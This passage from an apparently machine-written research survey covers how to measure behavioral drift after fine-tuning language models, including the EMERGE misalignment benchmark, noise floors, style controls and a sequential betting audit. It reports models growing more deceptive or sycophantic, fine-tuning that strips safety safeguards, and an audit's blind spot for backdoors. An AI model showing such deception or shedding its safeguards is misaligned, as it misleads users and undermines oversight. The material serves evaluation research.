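One response to this disagreement is to report several behaviors separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark with 3,202 test items for eight behaviors: abusive content, hostility to humanity, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It leaves out items from the domain of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on insecure code, for example, is not tested on writing malware.

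EMERGE divides the change in each behavior by its room to rise. If $r_b$ is the rate of behavior $b$, the shift is

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(\text{tuned}) - r_b(\text{base})}{1 - r_b(\text{base})}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5, because it covers half of the remaining distance to 100%, while the same 20-point rise from 0% gives only 0.2. This scaling allows comparison between behaviors with different starting rates, but it enlarges changes in behaviors that were already common. Deception had starting rates of 46% to 70%, so a shift of 0.425 for Gemma-4-31B corresponds to a rise of only about 13 to 23 points. Improvements can look even larger, since a fall from 70% to zero would give −2.3.

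Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and compared the resulting profiles with the usual single score, the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues introduced. The single score tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much less informative about which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores, the largest difference on any one behavior was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test items produced.

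With only 104 fine-tunes, so many exact ties imply that about half of them had the same score, probably zero. The main problem may therefore be that the eight questions miss some changes entirely. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code scored zero on these questions, even though discrimination shifted by 0.18. Training on one of the math datasets also scored zero, even though deception shifted by 0.31.

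The profiles also have weaknesses. Deception accounted for 63% of the largest disagreements between fine-tunes with the same score. EMERGE scores deception against reference answers, so a model that has only lost knowledge could appear more deceptive. Domingues and colleagues measured ability separately and think lost knowledge doesn't explain the shifts, but they could not rule it out. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some differences between profiles may come from chance in training.

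Measuring a profile for every new fine-tune takes a lot of work, so *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. The training data came from 213 public fine-tunes, which a judge model had scored on 1,523 prompts in 13 safety categories. The method also worked to some extent on fine-tunes and categories outside its training data. But because the add-on learns from the judge's scores, it is likely to reproduce the judge's mistakes.

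## Prompts, controls and statistical tests

A measure that can detect changes in values will still miss a change that the prompts do not bring out, and it may show a change that comes only from sampling. A researcher has to choose the prompts, measure the noise floor and rule out changes in length and style as the cause before interpreting a distance in any space.

### Choosing the prompts

Suppose a fine-tune changes a model's stance on 1% of prompts. We send 1,000 prompts to each model, and a judge labels every answer as support or opposition. On 990 prompts, each model is equally likely to support or oppose. On the other ten, which concern immigration, the base model always opposes and the fine-tuned model always supports. The overall share of support rises by one percentage point, but two sets of answers from the base model would differ by up to about 4.4 points 95% of the time. We would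 need about 39,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. On the ten immigration prompts alone, support goes from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10.

The choice of prompts also matters in the data kernel perspective space, where ten relevant ones did the work of about 50 others in the experiment by Helm and colleagues. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, give a formal account. They write the squared distance between the responses of models $f$ and $f'$ to a prompt $q$ as

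$$d^2(q) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \alpha_\ell(q)\,\phi_\ell(f,f')$$

Here $\phi_\ell$ measures how much the two models differ in direction $\ell$, and $\alpha_\ell(q)$ measures how strongly prompt $q$ brings out that difference. If $\alpha_\ell(q)$ is zero for a random prompt with probability $\rho_\ell$, then $m$ random prompts all miss direction $\ell$ with probability $\rho_\ell^m$. The paper proves that the risk of doing no better than chance at classifying models is at most the sum of these probabilities over the directions, plus a term that shrinks as the number of labeled models grows.

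If only one direction matters and 1% of prompts bring it out, 100 random prompts have a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 299 prompts, or 14 if 20% of prompts bring it out. These sample sizes make it likely that at least one prompt shows the difference, but averaging over prompts can still hide it, as the immigration example shows.

Helm, Ohata and Priebe also choose prompts without knowing in advance which are relevant. They collect many models' responses to a pilot set of prompts, record the distance between every pair of models on each prompt, and choose the prompts with large weights in the main patterns of those distances. On three auditing tasks, including the detection of sensitive training data, the chosen prompts worked better than those the method had marked as uninformative.

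With only a base model and one fine-tune, this method amounts to picking the prompts on which the two differed most. Some of those differences will be due to chance, so the distance measured on the same responses will be too large. Choosing prompts using one set of responses and measuring drift on another avoids this bias. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) splits its data by prompt for a similar reason. A language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference. A rank test then checks the proposal, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries among accepted proposals to 5%.

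### More prompts or more responses

A researcher who can afford a fixed number of responses has to divide them between new prompts and repeated answers to the same prompt. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, prove that the error in the matrix behind the map is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,\frac{n}{\sqrt{mr}} + \frac{\Gamma}{r}$$

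for $n$ models, $m$ prompts and $r$ responses per prompt, where $\Gamma$ is a limit on how much a model's embedded responses to one prompt vary. More prompts shrink only the first term. The second is a noise floor that falls only with more responses per prompt.

Suppose we compare a model with itself and its responses have a total variance of 0.3. With one response per prompt, the average squared distance is 0.6, whether we use 100 prompts or 10,000. With ten responses per prompt, it is 0.06. The self-distance correction also removes the floor, but it requires at least two responses to the same prompt. Two responses to each of many prompts is therefore a reasonable default for measuring average drift. Finding out which prompts the model now answers differently takes more responses per prompt, especially where its answers vary widely.

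Acharyya and colleagues leave open how best to divide sampling between prompts and repeats. They suggest treating two models as different only if their estimated positions are more than twice the error bound apart. This rule is cautious because the bound can be much larger than the actual error. In a test with eight models, two prompts and 304 responses per prompt, the actual error was 0.013 and the bound was 0.105.

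### The noise floor

The noise floor depends on the sampling settings and on the exact wording of the prompt. Nicholson also measured the word overlap between repeated answers from an unchanged model, calculated as the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

| Word overlap between repeated answers | gpt-4o-mini | llama3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, temperature 0 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
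| Reworded prompt, temperature 0 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Same prompt, temperature 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Reworded prompt, temperature 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

At temperature 0, replacing a few words in the prompt with synonyms changed the answers far more than rerunning the same prompt did, so both models should receive exactly the same text. To judge whether a change matters in practice, the variation caused by harmless rewordings can also serve as a second, higher noise floor. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) builds on this idea with a statistical test that does not count a difference as real if irrelevant rewordings could explain it.

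The format of a question, such as the order of its answer options, can also affect the result. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, tested one fine-tuned model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was "unknown". The model had to choose that answer at least 93% of the time to pass. Han put the options in ten different orders, and the model passed with two of them.

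Sampling the same model twice does not capture the randomness of training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data, repeated each run with five random seeds, and measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each resulting model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, with the same data and settings. Random sampling of answers alone would typically produce a range of at most about 0.05 among five identical models. Repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning than before, so a noise floor estimated only from the base model may be too low.

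These two kinds of noise can differ greatly in size. When Han tested one model twice, its rate of stereotyped answers changed by 0.013 percentage points. Across three training runs that differed only in their seeds, the rate varied by 0.68 points. Resampling is therefore enough to show that a particular fine-tuned model differs from its base model, but a claim about what the training data do to models needs several training runs.

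In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first checks that his drift measure reads zero for two samples of the same model. He then tests it on known amounts of drift, produced by fine-tuning on medical advice with a rising share of subtly harmful answers. When he finds no change, he reports how large a change could have gone undetected. With 180 prompts for each of two behaviors and 35 for a third, his method could detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

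The 180 prompts were six paraphrases of each of 30 questions, and Kaplan treated the question as the unit of analysis. If a model answered all six paraphrases of each question alike, the 180 prompts would provide no more information than 30, and a margin of error calculated as if the prompts were independent would be about 2.4 times too small.

Kaplan's results at different doses also show that researchers need to fix and report whether the model reasons before it answers. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B's answers looked the same after training on 75% harmful data as after training on correct advice alone, and a change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A drift figure from one reasoning setting may therefore not hold for the other.

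### Controls for length and style

Fine-tuning for any purpose tends to change the length and format of a model's answers, so attributing a change to one feature of the training data requires other fine-tunes for comparison. Han's study shows how difficult this attribution is. He trained Qwen3.8-27B on 519 Korean answers that a program had rewritten in a short, plain style. The share of the model's answers with bullet points fell from 97% to under 1%, and the median length fell from at least 1,329 characters to about 150 in one run.

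Han then measured how often the model picked a person in answer to a social question when it should have answered "unknown", a behavior that the training did not target. The base model did so on 18.6% of 8,139 questions. To find out why this rate changed, he kept the prompts and training settings fixed and varied only the answers the model learned from.

| Training answers | Change in answer rate, three seeds (points) | Mean |
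|---|---|---|
| Long originals | −1.39, −1.60, −1.60 | −1.53 |
| Originals cut to the short length | −0.58, −0.01, −0.87 | −0.49 |
| Short, restyled answers | +1.34, +0.46, +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Short answers that keep hedges and questions | −0.64, +1.71, −2.52 | −0.48 |

The form of the training answers matters, since the means in the first and third rows differ by 2.34 points (95% interval 1.18 to 3.60). Comparing with the base model alone would have given a difference of only 0.82 points, because training on the long originals lowered the rate.

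The second row was meant to separate the effect of length from that of style. Han had decided in advance that a result like the third row would point to length, one like the first would point to the rewriting, and one in between would be inconclusive. The result was in between. The cut answers were also a poor control. Cutting lowered the share of answers with hedges from 52% to 24% and removed most of the clarifying questions. The models trained on the cut answers also still wrote about 1,300 characters, so they did not learn the shorter length.

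The answers in the fourth row were short but kept their hedges, and the models learned to write briefly. But the three runs differed so much that this control could not identify the cause either.

Han had more success when he assigned length directly. The restyled model gave about 22 percentage points fewer of the investment-risk warnings that Korean industry rules call for. When he instructed both models to write 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters, the gap shrank to 3 to 5 points at the two longer settings and was indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter ones. Differences in length are enough to reproduce most of the loss, but this does not prove that they caused it. Han had also tried adjusting for length statistically, which reversed the sign of the effect, but he rejected that result because length is itself a consequence of the training. For the warnings, he could not confirm afterward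 that each set of responses came from the intended model, so these numbers are less reliable than those in the table.

Another option is to compare only responses of similar length. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had pretrained models and their chat versions continue the same human-written openings. They kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length. This prevents length from explaining the difference. But if the two models' usual lengths hardly overlap, the few responses left will be unusual for at least one of them.

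Fraser and colleagues controlled for the process of fine-tuning itself by having the small Llama model answer the questions in its training set and then training it on its own answers. It ended up far less harmful than the models trained on human-written answers to the same questions, so most of the harm came from the new content or format rather than from the process of fine-tuning. The same control would work with any measure of drift.

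A detector can work differently after fine-tuning changes the model's answers, as the guards' flags on harmless prompts showed. Han used two programs to detect risk warnings, one strict and one loose. The strict program found 44% of the warnings that the loose one found in the restyled model's answers, but 99% of those it found in the answers of a model he had trained to give warnings. Comparing two detectors in this way requires no human labels and shows whether a drift figure depends on the choice of detector.

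### Betting on a difference

A statistical test can show whether a difference between two models exceeds the noise. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that needs only the models' responses. It works like a series of bets that the two models differ. An auditor can check the result after every batch of prompts and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

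1. The auditor sends the same prompt to both models.
2. A scoring function turns each response into a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity.
3. A small neural network $\phi$, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, assigns each score a value between −0.5 and 0.5. It learns to give high values to scores typical of the base model and low values to those typical of the fine-tuned model.
4. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each prompt, multiplies it by

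$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b_{\text{base}}) - \phi(b_{\text{tuned}})}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $b_{\text{base}}$ and $b_{\text{tuned}}$ are the two scores.

5. If the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, the auditor declares a change. Otherwise, the network trains on the new scores and the next prompt follows.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0$ and the network has learned to output 0.2 for low toxicity and −0.2 for high toxicity. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if only the fine-tuned model's response is toxic, and by 0.6 if only the base model's is. It doesn't change if both responses have the same toxicity score.

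The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest change the auditor will accept. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest average difference $\phi(b_{\text{base}}) - \phi(b_{\text{tuned}})$ that any network of the permitted kind can achieve. If that distance is at most $\epsilon$, the expected value of $S$ is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which is never above 1, so no betting strategy gains on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% however often the auditor looks.

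The number of prompts needed depends on how fast the wealth grows. At a typical growth of 1% per prompt, it reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.0038, it grows more slowly and takes about 490 prompts to reach 20.

### What the audit detected

Richter and colleagues removed the safeguards of three chat models by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions of each during training. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. The test needed fewer prompts to detect more distant versions. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

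They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five groups of unrelated tasks, all of which raised its average toxicity. They set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance they measured between the original model and the same model with a different temperature and other sampling settings. At that strict tolerance, the test detected all five fine-tuned models in every run of 4,000 prompts. As they raised the tolerance toward a fine-tuned model's distance from the original, the detection rate fell, as expected.

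In the translation test, the tolerance was the distance produced by adding worked examples to Llama's prompt, about 0.0072. The test compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a separate multilingual model rather than a fine-tune of Llama, and detected a difference in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. This was an easy case because Aya's average translation score was 0.297 and Llama's was 0.168, while the worked examples had raised Llama's only to 0.177.

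The tolerance is hard to set precisely. For two of the models without safeguards, the estimated distance kept rising as Richter and colleagues used more data. The guarantee against false alarms holds for the true distance, so a tolerance estimated from too little data may be too strict.

The test also needs many prompts to detect a rare change. The wealth can at most double on any one prompt, so at least five prompts must show a change before it reaches 20. If 1% of prompts bring out the change, that takes about 500 prompts, even with a perfect scoring function and the best possible bets. Richter and colleagues therefore warn that the test is not designed for backdoors, behaviors that appear only after a specific trigger.

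### The scoring function is a measurement space

The audit controls false alarms in any space, but the auditor still has to choose the space by choosing the scoring function. In the car ban example, tune A reversed the model's style and tune B reversed its stance. A score of 1 for support and 0 for opposition lets the test detect B but not A. If the score is instead 1 for bullet points and 0 for prose, the test can detect only A. A test using a toxicity score would probably miss both, because a model can reverse its opinion on car bans without becoming more toxic.

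The network also receives only the scores, not their prompts, so the audit can miss opposite changes on two policies, as MAUVE can. Auditing each topic separately would reveal them, but the auditor would need to lower $\alpha$ for each audit to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

### Checking a measure with two known changes

The following check is a proposal based on the evidence in these sections, not an established procedure. It extends Kaplan's known doses by testing how a measure responds to style and stance separately.

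1. Fix the prompts, the sampling and reasoning settings, and the encoder or judge.
2. Compute the distance between two samples from the base model, and repeat this several times to see how much it varies. Also fine-tune the base model on its own answers with several seeds, to include the noise from training.
3. Make one fine-tune that changes only style, by training on the base model's answers in a new format with the same stances. Make another that changes only stance, by training on answers that take the opposite side in the same format and at the same length. Use several seeds for each.
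4. Have people who do not know which model wrote each answer confirm that the first fine-tune left stances alone. Compare length, formatting and common function words to confirm that the second left style alone. Han's cut answers show how easily a control changes more than its designer intended.
5. Apply the measure to both fine-tunes and report both distances next to the noise floor.

In the car ban example, the average distance between individual answers was 1.67 for the change of style and 0.59 for the change of stance, against a noise floor of 0.47. If a new fine-tune also produced a distance of 0.59, the cause could be either a complete reversal of opinion or a mild change of format. A change in stance labels would be much better evidence of a change in values, because the change of style did not affect those labels.

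The two changes should be about equally large, for example by altering the same share of answers. Otherwise, the comparison will favor the larger one. The result applies only to the kinds of change tested. An encoder that ignores bullet points may still react strongly to length, and one that separates support from opposition on car bans may not do so on immigration.
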